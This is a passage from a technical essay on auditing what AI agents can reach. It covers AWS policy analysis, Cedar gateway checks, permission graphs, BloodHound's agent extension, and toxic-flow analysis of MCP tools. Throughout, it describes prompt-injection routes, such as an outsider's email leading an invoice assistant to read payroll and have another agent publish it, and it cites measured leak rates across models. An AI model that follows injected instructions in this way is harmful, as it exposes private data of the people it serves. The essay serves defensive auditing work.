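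The model is only useful if it matches the software that makes AWS's real decisions. Barnett and colleagues compared the two on about 1,500 combinations of policies, chosen to cover the ways different policy types can interact, and the results agreed every time. This is good evidence but not proof that the model matches the software. The tests also revealed two unusual cases that AWS's documentation did not fully describe, so AWS changed the documentation. Because the documentation can be incomplete, a formula that an auditor derives from it, like the one above, deserves some caution.

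AWS uses the tool internally, for instance to find every principal that can reach sensitive customer data. Its median response time is 182 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to prevent frequent checks.

### IAM Access Analyzer

AWS offers its customers IAM Access Analyzer for these questions. It began by analysing single policies. To work out who outside the organisation can access a resource and what they can do, it runs Zelkova repeatedly on the resource's policy with increasingly specific questions. It reports this access even if no one has used it.

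In June 2025, AWS (2025) added an analysis of access from inside the organisation, initially for S3 buckets and two database services. It considers identity-based and resource-based policies, boundaries and both kinds of organisation-wide policy, then lists the roles and users that can reach a resource. This is probably the closest thing to a ready-made answer for an agent on AWS. An administrator could select the payroll bucket and check whether the reporting agent's role is listed.

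AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes several limits of the tool's internal analysis. It covers only resources that the administrator has selected, so a payroll bucket that nobody selected produces no findings. It isn't available to organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. It also doesn't evaluate session policies, so it would presumably report that the reporting agent's role can read the payroll summary even if session policies had blocked that access in every session so far. For an audit, overstating access is better than missing it. The external analysis also errs towards overstating access, reporting a finding that is possibly a false alarm when it can't rule out access by outsiders.

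The findings can also lag behind the policies, so a team that changes permissions several times a day could be looking at outdated results. According to AWS, the external analysis normally picks up a changed policy within about 30 minutes, but in rare cases it takes until the next periodic scan, up to 24 hours later.

A team can catch a mistake in a policy before it takes effect by running the custom policy checks described in AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. These checks test whether a new version of a policy allows anything the old one did not, whether it allows a particular forbidden action, and whether it opens a resource to the public. But they use only the policies the team submits. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* notes that they can't determine whether an account belongs to a given organisation, so they can't compare policies whose effect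 depends on membership. Passing a check on one policy therefore doesn't establish the agent's effective permissions.

### Cedar and agents' tool calls

AWS designed its original policy language before anyone analysed it in this way. It later designed Cedar, an open-source policy language for applications, with analysis in mind. *Cedar* (2024) describes the design as a balance between expressiveness, safety, speed and ease of analysis. For example, the language has no loops, which makes policies easier to turn into formulas.

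A Cedar policy either permits or forbids a principal's action on a resource, under stated conditions. Cedar refuses a request if no policy permits it or if any policy forbids it, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error during evaluation. Ignoring a permit policy is harmless, but ignoring a forbid policy removes its protection for that request, so policies are worth checking for possible errors before use.

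The same paper describes a translation of Cedar policies into formulas that is sound, complete and decidable. This means the analysis will find an offending request if the policies allow one, any request it finds is one the policies allow, and a solver can in principle always reach an answer. To check whether a rewritten set of policies is equivalent to the old one, the solver searches for a request that only one set allows. If none exists, they are equivalent.

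AWS now applies Cedar to agents through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running them. The policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call and blocks any that no policy permits. The checks run outside the agent's code, so they still apply when malicious text misleads the model.

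Each policy can depend on who the user is and on the inputs of the tool call. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example policy that permits a bulk discount only if the customer has platinum status and the order contains at least 50 items, with certain products excluded. The gateway can hide tools that the policies would never allow the agent to use, so a scanner that connects through the gateway as the agent may get a shorter list of tools than the servers offer.

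Before the policies take effect, the analysis can prove that a policy never permits anything, for example because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. It can also prove that a policy permits every call to a tool, for example because one condition covers orders below 100 items and an alternative covers all other orders. The analysis also finds conflicts between policies. In one of AWS's examples, one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for them, so gold customers can't get any refunds.

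Comparing the old and new versions of a policy is probably the most useful check for a reviewer. In an AWS example, a policy excludes limited-edition products from a discount. An author then adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer policy looks stricter. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive for discounts and unchanged for refunds.

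These checks also help when a language model writes the policy. An administrator can describe a rule in English, and AWS has a model convert it into Cedar. AWS then checks that the policy refers to real tools and inputs, and looks for logical errors like those above. Neither check can confirm that the policy expresses what the administrator wanted. If the model wrote a refund limit of $5,000 when the administrator asked for $500, the policy would probably pass both checks.

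A team can also write its own requirement, for instance that no permitted refund exceeds $500, and check the policies against it. A successful proof would cover every possible refund call through that gateway, but not calls that reach the refund service by another route. The agent could also still issue ten refunds of $499, because each call satisfies the rule. For limits that span several calls, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes support for a second language, Dogwood, whose conditions can depend on earlier calls in the session.

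### What the policies leave out

A solver can show that some value would satisfy a condition, but not whether that value will ever occur. For example, if a role may read payroll only from the office network, the solver will find that a request from an office address is allowed. Whether the agent can send traffic from that address depends on how the network is set up.

The inputs of a tool call raise a more awkward problem because the model supplies them. The discount policy requires at least 50 items, but the gateway checks this against the number in the call. If the agent enters 50 for an order of five and the discount service doesn't check the order itself, the customer gets the discount even though the proof is still correct. The customer's status is safer because it comes from the user's token, but anyone who can edit customer records in the system that issues the token may be able to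 change what the agent is allowed to do.

Applications often have their own permissions too. A cloud policy may let an agent connect to a database, while the database's accounts determine which tables it can read, so an analysis of the cloud policy alone can't show which tables those are. For the invoice assistant, a Cedar policy could restrict its file-reading tool to file names in the invoice folder, but the policy wouldn't describe what Mara's account can open. If the assistant had another way to use that account, it could still reach payroll.

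An auditor also can't load every product's policies into one solver, because the products don't share a policy language. Barnett and colleagues could not use existing analyses for other languages because those languages and their decision logic differ from AWS's. Google has a separate Policy Analyzer for its own cloud, which gained support for questions about agent identities in June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Policy Intelligence release notes*. Even if an administrator used AWS's tools to show that the reporting agent's role cannot read the payroll bucket, the agent could still publish salaries that the invoice assistant had read from the file store and passed along.

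## Building a graph of what an agent can reach across systems

No single system records the whole route from the payroll folder through the invoice assistant to a published web page. To find such routes, an operator can combine the systems' records into a permission graph, a network of identities, agents, tools and resources whose links show who can use, control or act as what. A program can then start at any employee or agent and follow the links to find everything that employee or agent can reach.

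### Nodes and links

The identities, agents, tools and resources are the graph's nodes. The administrator's table for the invoice assistant already supplies most of the links:

| Link | Meaning | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| may invoke | Can send requests to the agent | Each of the forty employees → assistant |
| may edit | Can change the agent's instructions or tools | Mara → assistant |
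| owns | Can also decide who else may use or edit it | Mara → assistant |
| acts as | The agent's actions reach a system under this account | Assistant → Mara's file-store account |
| calls | Can start another agent or workflow | Assistant → reporting agent |
| can read | Can see the contents | Assistant → invoice mailbox; Mara's file-store account → invoice folder and payroll folder |
| can change | Can create, alter or delete | Assistant → tickets; reporting agent → web pages |

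Each link points in the direction of control or access. *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (Robbins, 2025) explains this with groups in a Windows network. The link runs from the member to the group because members gain the group's privileges. A link from the group to the member would describe the same fact, but would wrongly suggest that the group controls its members.

The "acts as" link ends at Mara's file-store account because her stored connection covers only that service. If the link ended at Mara herself, the graph would wrongly show that the assistant can read her email. If the assistant's file tool is read-only, the link also shouldn't pass on any write access Mara has.

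The "can read" and "can change" links should reflect effective permissions. Robbins advises modelling the outcome of a system's decision and leaving out the steps that produce it, so AWS's checks on the reporting agent would become one link, or none if a policy blocks the request. If a permission has conditions, the link should include them, and a cautious search assumes the agent can meet them.

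Permanent identifiers matter here as they did in the inventory, and Robbins warns against using user names or email addresses instead. If a collector confuses two people with the same name, the graph will contain a false route. If it fails to connect Mara's directory entry with her file-store account, the graph will lack the step where a real route crosses between the two systems.

According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that signs in to an MCP server gets access to every tool on that server, with no separate check for each, so the graph should link the agent to all of them, including those it has never used. A gateway that checks each call, like the one AWS offers, would justify drawing fewer links.

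*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent may be unable to open sensitive data but able to approve somebody else's access to it. Reviewers of data permissions can easily miss this ability. In a permission graph, it is a "can change" link to the permission itself.

### When links can be chained

Robbins co-created BloodHound, a tool from the security company SpecterOps that finds routes an attacker could use to take over accounts. SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* defines the links that BloodHound's search may follow. Whoever controls the node at the start of such a link must be able to take enough control of the node at the end to use that node's outgoing links. BloodHound stores other links for reference, but its search does not follow them.

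Editing an agent meets this definition, since an editor can rewrite the assistant's instructions so that it fetches payroll files. Invoking an agent gives less control, because an employee can only ask for payroll and the assistant may refuse. Treating "may invoke" as chainable assumes that the assistant might do anything it can for anyone who asks, as Miller's topology-based bound does. If software outside the model restricts the file tool to the invoice folder, the operator can safely leave payroll out of what the link passes on. An instruction telling the model not to open payroll is a much weaker reason to leave it out.

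Links with a vague meaning produce wrong results when a program chains them. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a single type of link, meaning that one party has permission "to access or influence" another. That may be enough for checking one access at a time. But suppose an employee can read a calendar, the calendar's entries influence an agent, and the agent can read payroll. Chaining the three links would suggest that the employee has access to payroll, even though someone who can only read the calendar can't use it to influence the agent.

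Surapani and colleagues recommend separate graphs for authority and for information, with the information graph showing where content came from and where it can go. For example, the outside senders who can email the invoice mailbox have no permission to invoke the assistant, so a search of the authority graph that starts from them won't reach payroll. Their text could still influence what the assistant does, and that possibility belongs in the information graph.

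BloodHound has produced an impossible route by following a link that doesn't always pass on access. The link, "Contains", connects a folder-like container in a Windows directory to the objects inside. simondotsh (2022) showed a route through it to the Domain Admins group, one of the most powerful in the network. The route required the group to inherit an access rule from its container, but Windows by default turns off that inheritance for protected groups like this one. The link was still reliable for policy settings that apply to everything in a container. SpecterOps now lists "Contains" among the links that BloodHound's search ignores in Windows directories.

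Some kinds of control need several permissions at once. In a Windows directory, for example, an attacker needs two separate rights to copy out password data. An ordinary search can't require both rights, because it follows any link it finds. Before the search, BloodHound looks for identities with both rights and adds a new link for the combination. It handles administrator roles the same way, checking the role and the objects it covers before adding a link to an account the role can take over. A reviewer can open some of these added links to see the records behind them and what to fix.

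### Searching the graph

A standard method called breadth-first search finds everything within reach of a starting node:

```
reachable(start):
    seen = {start};  queue = [start];  result = {}
    while queue is not empty:
        take the next node x from queue
        for each link from x to y:
            if the link is "can read" or "can change":
                add (operation, y) to result
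            else if the link is chainable and y is not in seen:
                add y to seen and queue, and record x as the way to y
    return result
```

Each node enters the queue at most once, and the program examines each link at most once. The running time for *n* nodes and *m* links is therefore O(*n* + *m*), so it grows at most in proportion to the size of the graph. The recorded steps also give a route to each node that uses the fewest links.

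The result resembles what *SoK* (2025) calls an action's impact scope, which graph-based research defines as all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph. The result here also includes the operation, since reading the payroll folder is different from changing it.

Suppose Tom is one of the forty employees who may use the invoice assistant. He has no other permission in any of the systems in the example. A search from Tom runs as follows:

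| Node taken from the queue | Added to the result | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Tom | | Assistant |
| Assistant | Read invoice mailbox; create tickets | Mara's file-store account; reporting agent |
| Mara's file-store account | Read invoice folder; read payroll folder | |
| Reporting agent | Create and publish web pages | |

The search returns five kinds of access that Tom's own permissions don't include. The company built the assistant so that people like Tom could find out about invoices, so not all of this access is a problem. Only the payroll access is unintended, and the recorded route (Tom → assistant → Mara's file-store account → payroll folder) shows that it comes through Mara's account.

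An auditor may prefer to start from the payroll folder and follow the links backwards. This takes the same time and returns everyone who can reach the folder. In this example, that is Mara and all forty employees, although the file store would list only Mara.

A governance professional in healthcare describes the same route in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026). A colleague who can open patients' health records builds an agent and shares it, and someone without that access gets the records by using the agent. This requires only ordinary sharing, though one practitioner's concern doesn't show how often it happens.

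The search described so far uses only existing links, but an identity may also have permission to create new ones, for instance by adding itself to a group or making an access key for another account. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023, since revised) reviews more than 14,000 AWS operations to find those that can pass permissions from one identity to another, and groups them into 219 patterns. Its program adds the links that an identity could create with its current permissions, works out what the identity would gain, and repeats this in search of a route to the target permission. This captures more of what an agent could eventually do than a search of existing links alone.

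Their running example follows the 2019 Capital One breach, which exposed more than 100 million of the bank's customer records. The attacker controlled a cloud server that acted under one role, used that role to take on another, and read the bank's storage under the second. In the terms used here, the route has two "acts as" links and one "can read" link.

### Removing a link

A company that wants to keep Tom out of payroll can break the route at any link, but the side effects differ:

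| Link removed | What Tom loses | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tom may invoke the assistant | All five kinds of access | The other 39 employees can still reach payroll |
| Assistant acts as Mara's file-store account | Both folders | The assistant can't open any invoice files |
| Mara's file-store account can read payroll | Payroll folder | Mara can't do part of her job |
| Assistant calls the reporting agent | Publishing web pages | Tom can still reach payroll |

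Replacing a link may work better than removing one. The company could create a file-store account that can read only the invoice folder and have the assistant use that account. Payroll would disappear from the results for all forty employees, and the assistant would work as before.

Removing a link doesn't end access if another route leads to the same place. If the reporting agent also acted as Mara's file-store account, Tom could still reach payroll through that agent after the assistant lost its own link. Zhou and Zhang describe a proposal called VERA, in which revoking a delegation doesn't end access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent route remains valid. An administrator should therefore repeat the search after each change.

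Somebody also has to choose which links to remove from a large graph. Standard algorithms can quickly find the smallest set of links whose removal cuts off one starting point from one target. It is harder to make an attacker's shortest route as long as possible with a limited number of removals. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) notes that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. The paper's algorithms use the structure of Windows networks to make the problem manageable there.

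### BloodHound's extension for Entra agents

On 28 July 2026, SpecterOps (2026) announced an extension that adds Microsoft's agents to BloodHound Enterprise, the paid version of its tool. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* describes the extension as in preview. The extension's collector reads the settings of agents and workflows, and BloodHound connects them to its existing graph of Entra accounts and Azure resources.

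Shamir (2026), head of research and development at SpecterOps, explains the extension's links in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*. His main example resembles Tom's route to payroll. A low-privileged employee can invoke a Copilot Studio agent that uses its builder's credentials, and the builder can open sensitive Azure resources. A link called AZAgent_ActsAs connects the agent to the identity it uses. BloodHound creates the link only after confirming that the agent doesn't run with the caller's own access.

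These links are probably common. Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, says in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that Copilot Studio uses the creator's credentials for a tool's connection by default. An administrator can remove all such links from an environment at once by disallowing creators' credentials, because Microsoft applies the change immediately to every tool of every existing agent there.

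Some agents don't require callers to sign in, so anyone with the web link can use them. If such an agent also uses its builder's credentials, an anonymous caller may reach resources that normally require an account. Shamir notes that different teams may review the two settings in different places, and each may find the setting it reviews acceptable. Microsoft lets administrators require an Entra sign-in for every interaction with an agent. This removes the anonymous route but doesn't affect a signed-in employee like Tom.

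People who can edit an agent have more control than callers do. A co-author can change the agent's instructions or tools while it continues to use somebody else's credentials, which lets the co-author choose both the action and the data. Shamir's list of what the extension covers in Copilot Studio includes an agent's owners and the people who may invoke it but doesn't mention co-authors, so customers should check whether the graph includes them.

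The extension also traces agents' access into Power Automate, Microsoft's product for building automated workflows, called flows. An agent can start a flow, which can start a second flow that uses its own connections. At that point, access may no longer depend on which employee made the request, so an administrator who checks only the employee's and the agent's permissions would miss what the second flow can do.

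The extension also links each blueprint to its agent identities, and links those identities to the account entries that Entra uses for roles and permissions, so a search can continue into Azure. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant, and each agent identity may also have one user account. An attacker who steals a blueprint credential could therefore gain up to 501 identities in one tenant (the blueprint principal, 250 agent identities and 250 user accounts), and more if other tenants use the same blueprint.

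### What the extension leaves out

Shamir lists several relationships that the extension doesn't create because SpecterOps can't yet collect and validate them reliably:

- who else may use a shared connection
- which identity a connection gives access to
- who may run a flow without being able to edit it
- several relationships that govern the use of data and services in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications

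In Foundry, the extension covers projects and some role assignments, while the agents themselves are still under development.

The missing link between a connection and an identity is a substantial gap, especially for flows, which Shamir gives as an important example of execution under another identity. BloodHound can show that an agent starts a flow and that the flow uses a connection, but the search presumably stops there, before it reaches the account and its data.

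BloodHound could show that Tom is allowed to invoke the invoice assistant and that the assistant acts as Mara. But SpecterOps' announcement lists Windows directories, Entra, AWS, Okta, GitHub and Jamf as parts of the combined graph, and doesn't mention folder permissions in a file store. So the administrator might have to look up Mara's access to payroll by hand or write a collector for it, which BloodHound allows.

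### Including or omitting uncertain links

Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if someone can defend what its links mean. Leaving out doubtful links reduces the time a security team wastes on routes that don't exist, but it can also hide real ones.

SpecterOps made the opposite choice in MSSQLHound, its free collector for Microsoft SQL Server. By default, it includes links that might be usable but need checking, such as those based on stored credentials, according to SpecterOps' *MSSQLHound Now Available in Go* (2026). Users can turn these off to get fewer false positives, according to Thompson's *MSSQLHound*, the tool's documentation. The difference may reflect who uses each product. A security tester can quickly test whether a doubtful route works, whereas a company that acts on every reported route bears the consequences of each mistake.

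BloodHound's model of Windows networks makes a similar compromise. It includes routes that a firewall might block and ignores rules that explicitly deny access, because SpecterOps' staff rarely saw either make a difference in the hundreds of networks they examined. Both choices can cause false alarms. Ignoring denials would be harder to defend for AWS, where an explicit denial is an ordinary way to limit a role.

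Shamir calls it conservative to leave out unconfirmed links, while *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* calls it conservative to assume that any channel between two agents carries influence both ways, because a reply can contain instructions. In the invoice example, that assumption adds a link from the reporting agent back to the assistant, so the graph would show a possible route to payroll for anyone who could edit the reporting agent.

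Uncertainty also builds up along a route. If each of three links has an independent 80% chance of being real, the whole route has about a 51% chance of being real. Similarly, if a collector misses 10% of real links at random, the graph will be missing about 27% of real three-link routes.

Omitting a link is usually the worse error in an audit, as it was with AWS's findings. *FAVA* (2026) applies a solver to agents' permission graphs, but its guarantees cover only the information in the graph, so its proofs don't account for missing links.

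An operator doesn't have to settle on one choice for the whole graph. The display can give each link a status:

| Status | Evidence | Display |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A current record from the system, or a successful test | Solid line, with the source and date |
| Inferred | An assumption or a rule that combines other records | Dashed line, with the records and the rule |
| Unknown | The collector could not read the record that would settle it | Dotted line, with the name of the missing record |

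The program can then search twice, first using only confirmed links and then using all three kinds:

reach by confirmed links ⊆ actual reach ⊆ reach by all links

The left side holds if the confirmed links are real and can be chained together, and the right side holds if no real link is missing altogether. Suppose the collector records that the assistant uses its author's credentials, but not which account they belong to. The first search would show that Tom can reach the mailbox, tickets and web pages. The second would add both folders as possibilities that depend on one unknown link. An administrator could identify that link by asking Mara which account she connected.

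Hu and Khurshid have automated this kind of questioning. One version of their tool is for customers who don't want to disclose their full configuration. It starts with permissions marked as unknown, queries the customer about them one at a time, and reports a route only when answers have confirmed every step. A trained model chooses the questions to keep their number low. The tool doesn't record a "no", so a permission the customer says is absent looks the same as one the customer declined to discuss. An audit should record the two separately, because only a "no" rules out the routes that depend on that permission.

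A link may exist even if the documentation rules it out. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* reports that an Entra role meant for managing agents also let its holders take ownership of other applications' accounts. They could then add credentials and act as those applications. Before Microsoft fixed this, a collector that built its links from the role's description would have missed the route.

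### Evidence on accuracy and scale

SpecterOps sells BloodHound Enterprise. Neither its announcement nor Shamir's article reports how many of the routes the extension finds actually work, or how many real routes it misses. No independent test of the extension seems to exist yet. The closest evidence comes from comparable tools for AWS, and much of it is from researchers testing their own tools.

*CloudLens* (2024) compares its tool, CloudExploit, with PMapper, a free program that maps how AWS users and roles can gain further permissions. The paper cites an earlier study that rated PMapper the most accurate of the public tools. CloudExploit found 507 users vulnerable to attack. PMapper found significantly fewer, mostly because it looked for only one kind of attack, while CloudExploit looked for six.

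Hu and Khurshid identified five ways to gain permissions in AWS and checked four existing detectors against them. No detector fully covered any of the five, and PMapper missed three entirely, including running code under another identity, which is probably the closest match to editing an agent that has somebody else's credentials. Even the best available tool can therefore omit a whole class of links.

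They also report that their tool found every escalation (a route to permissions beyond those originally granted) that the other tools missed. Most of the test cases came from a benchmark they built with a language model and checked by hand, but they also used 31 public cases and two real company configurations. Every configuration in the benchmark contains an escalation, so the results can show how many escalations a tool misses but give little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms on safe configurations.

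The two real configurations had on average 204 users, roles and other entities, with about 18,000 connections between them. NetSPI's *ADPathFinder* describes a far larger graph, from a security test with twenty thousand users and hundreds of thousands of links. One breadth-first search of a graph that size should be quick, and even a search from every user would take only several billion steps.

Collecting the data can take much longer. SpecterOps says the original version of MSSQLHound took days in large companies or never finished. The new version cut a run in the company's lab from 17 minutes to under 17 seconds, mainly by querying several servers at once. A collector also needs permission to read the records. According to Thompson's documentation, some accounts will be missing from the graph without certain read permissions.

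## Detecting dangerous combinations of tools and data

The search that started from Tom listed five kinds of access separately, so it did not reveal a more serious possibility. Someone outside the company could send the invoice mailbox an email that misleads the assistant into opening payroll and then having the reporting agent publish the contents. This attack needs several permissions at once, and an ordinary graph search can't require that all of them be present.

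BloodHound's added links cover a few known combinations. A composability model covers combinations in general by computing what an agent can do when it uses a set of permissions together.

### Rules with several preconditions

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents these cases with a directed hypergraph, a network in which one link can start from several nodes. Each link is a rule that makes its effects possible once all its preconditions hold. A link in an ordinary graph has only one precondition.

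In the invoice example, the administrator can take five facts from the permission lists:

- A: anyone outside the company can email the invoice mailbox.
- B: the assistant can read that mailbox.
- C: the assistant can read payroll through Mara's account.
- D: the assistant can call the reporting agent.
- E: the reporting agent can publish web pages.

Three rules connect them:

A ∧ B → U (outside text can reach the assistant's model)

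D ∧ E → W (the assistant can get text published)

U ∧ C ∧ W → L (an outsider could get payroll published)

A method called forward chaining works out everything that follows:

```
closure(facts, rules):
    known = facts
    repeat:
        new = effects of every rule whose preconditions are all in known
        if new adds nothing to known: return known
        add new to known
```

The first pass adds U and W. The second adds L, because U, C and W now all hold. The third adds nothing, so the program stops and reports a possible leak.

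A faster version keeps a counter of each rule's unmet preconditions. Whenever a fact becomes known, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it, and a rule applies when its counter reaches zero. For *n* facts and *m* rules with at most *k* preconditions each, this takes O(*n* + *mk*) time. Spera notes that the method is equivalent to a form of logical inference described in 1976.

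The rules cautiously assume that the assistant might follow instructions in an email and that the reporting agent might publish whatever it receives. L therefore means that nothing in the arrangement prevents the leak, as with Miller's topology-based bound. The method also treats known facts as permanent, so it can't represent a permission that works only once. Limits on how much data an agent accumulates require tracking while the agent runs.

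### Why separate reviews miss the leak

Spera's main theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The smallest example has two capabilities and one rule that needs both. In the invoice example, the assistant accounts for facts A to D and the reporting agent for E. Neither group leads to L by itself, but together they do. If two reviewers each checked one agent for this leak, both could approve.

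This can't happen in an ordinary graph, where anything reachable from two starting points together is also reachable from one of them, so an operator could search from each agent separately and merge the results. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. His contribution is mainly to apply that mathematics to AI agents.

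Facts A to E form a minimal unsafe set, because removing any one of them prevents the leak. The company can therefore change whichever fact is easiest to change. Confirming that the set is minimal and unsafe takes six runs of forward chaining, one with all five facts and five that each leave out a different fact. Giving the assistant an account that can open only the invoice folder removes fact C, so the same repair that keeps Tom out of payroll also prevents this leak.

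A new tool can matter more when an agent already has many others. Spera claims in one theorem that added capabilities bring diminishing gains, but his smallest example contradicts this. In that example, the first capability adds only itself, while the second adds itself and the forbidden effect. Operators should therefore repeat the analysis for every new tool, even one that looks minor.

Spera also examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks. In 42.6% of them, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together. The tasks were ordinary, so this figure does not measure how often combinations are dangerous. A program also inferred some of the dependencies. Still, the figure suggests that rules with several preconditions are too common to treat as exceptions. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.

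### The lethal trifecta

Someone still has to decide which rules to write. The best-known one comes from the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
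- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The danger arises because a language model receives one sequence containing both the user's request and any text its tools fetch, so it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from others. Willison coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this mixture of trusted and untrusted text.

He lists well over a dozen products in which people had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route through which the data could be sent out. When a user combines tools from different suppliers, no vendor can do this for them.

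The parts of a dangerous combination are also easy to overlook. An email tool can supply both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can send email to the mailbox. Data can leak out when an image loads from the web or when the user clicks a link.

Willison doubts that filtering products solve the problem. Vendors often claim that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which he considers too low for web security because an attacker can keep trying. He advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether.

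### Toxic flow analysis

Invariant Labs (2025), a research division of Snyk, turned this idea into an automated check called toxic flow analysis. The analysis builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools. It labels each tool with properties such as how trustworthy its content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then identifies and scores the sequences that would break a security rule. According to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), the analysis can use both an agent's configuration and data from its runs. The check first appeared in a preview of MCP-scan, which is now Snyk Agent Scan.

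The data leak warning in Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* involves three kinds of tool, called an untrusted content tool, a private data tool and a public sink tool. A public sink can get information back to the attacker, for instance by sending a message or posting on a public site. One tool may have all three roles. The reference also lists a separate warning for permanent damage, which needs only two components, presumably because the attacker doesn't have to get any data out.

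The invoice assistant's tools might receive these labels:

| Tool | Untrusted content | Private data | Public sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Yes, anyone can write to it | Yes, suppliers' bills | No |
| Read files as Mara | Possibly, if staff save suppliers' documents there | Yes, including payroll | No |
| Create tickets | No | No | Only if outsiders can read them |
| Call the reporting agent | Possibly, through its replies | No | Yes, it publishes web pages |

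The program builds each flow by taking one tool from each column. Counting only the definite labels gives 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 flows, one that could publish suppliers' bills and one that could publish payroll.

The last row shows how a scanner could miss both. A tool description such as "send a summary to the reporting agent" doesn't indicate that that agent publishes web pages. The permission graph contains that information, so an operator should check the labels against it.

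Neither Invariant Labs' announcement nor Snyk Labs' gives an error rate. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, has assessed the technique twice in its regular survey of new technologies. *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) described it as promising but still at an early stage. The April 2026 edition calls it a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but keeps it in the same category, "Assess". This is a favourable opinion from outside Snyk, but it includes no measurements.

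### How many combinations there are

Invariant Labs argues that securing an agent means considering the power set of its tools, which is every possible selection of them. For 20 tools, the numbers are:

| Selection | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 20 × 19 / 2 | 190 |
| Triples | 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 | 1,140 |
| All subsets | 2²⁰ | 1,048,576 |

Each additional tool doubles the number of subsets. A reviewer who checked one subset a minute, day and night, would need about two years to check every subset of 20 tools.

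An auditor doesn't have to check every combination of tools separately, because in forward chaining extra facts never remove an effect. If all 20 tools together can't produce a leak under the rules, no smaller selection of them can, so one run is enough to rule out a leak.

If the run does find a leak, labels help to locate the tools responsible. For each of the 20 tools, the reviewer answers whether it brings in untrusted content, whether it reads private data and whether it can send data out, which makes 60 answers in all. Suppose four tools bring in untrusted content, three read private data and two can send data out. The reviewer then has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 flows to examine instead of all 1,140 possible sets of three tools.

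Labels save work only if the operator knows in advance which combinations to look for. For example, an agent that could both change a supplier's bank details and approve payments could send money to a fraudster, which is why finance departments normally give these duties to different people. The labels for data leaks don't cover this combination, so the operator would need two more labels and another rule to detect it.

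### How often public tools supply the ingredients

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how often public MCP servers supply the three ingredients. They took servers from two hosting sites and an open-source list, keeping only those in ready-to-run packages. Their program connected to each server and collected the name, description and accepted inputs of every tool, finding 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers.

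A language model then labelled the tools from their descriptions, and three people checked the labels, settling disagreements by majority vote. This stage identified 5,666 tools, or 46%, as potentially risky. The researchers next had a real agent application call these tools, using fake secrets where possible, and confirmed that 1,062 had at least one of the risky abilities.

| Confirmed ability | Tools | Servers with such a tool |
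|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

Some tools and servers count in several rows. (The breakdown of servers adds up to 368 rather than 370, a small unexplained difference.)

Only two of the servers, about 0.15%, have all three ingredients on their own. But an agent may connect to many servers, and if it used ten chosen at random, the chance of having all three ingredients would be roughly 20%. People don't choose servers at random, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the figure for single servers is a poor guide to the risk for agents.

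The confirmed numbers are probably too low. About 30% of the servers required hard-to-obtain credentials for outside services, and others needed elaborate software or failed to run. Some of the 4,604 tools that the researchers flagged but did not confirm may therefore be risky.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether combinations of tools actually leak data. They ran ten sets of three tools ten times each. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine of the sets leaked at least once. The set that never leaked combined a web reader, a work planner and a music catalogue. The researchers suggest that the model rarely connects such unrelated tools. A check based only on labels would give the same warning for all ten sets.

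Whether an agent leaks data also depends on its model. In a separate test, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most runs. The test used 2025 models and three styles of malicious text, so this resistance may not hold against other attacks. An audit of effective authority should still count a leak as possible if the only obstacle is the model's usual refusal.

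There doesn't seem to be a newer count of servers with all three ingredients. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 live MCP servers on the internet in July 2026 and audited 414, but it lists flaws in individual servers and doesn't examine combinations. A count can also go out of date quickly. Of 464 servers the paper confirmed in one run, 193 were missing from another run three days later.

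The share of tools that can change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a study of 177,436 tools cited in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026). This increase probably gives agents more ways to do damage or send data out.

### Wrong labels and too many warnings

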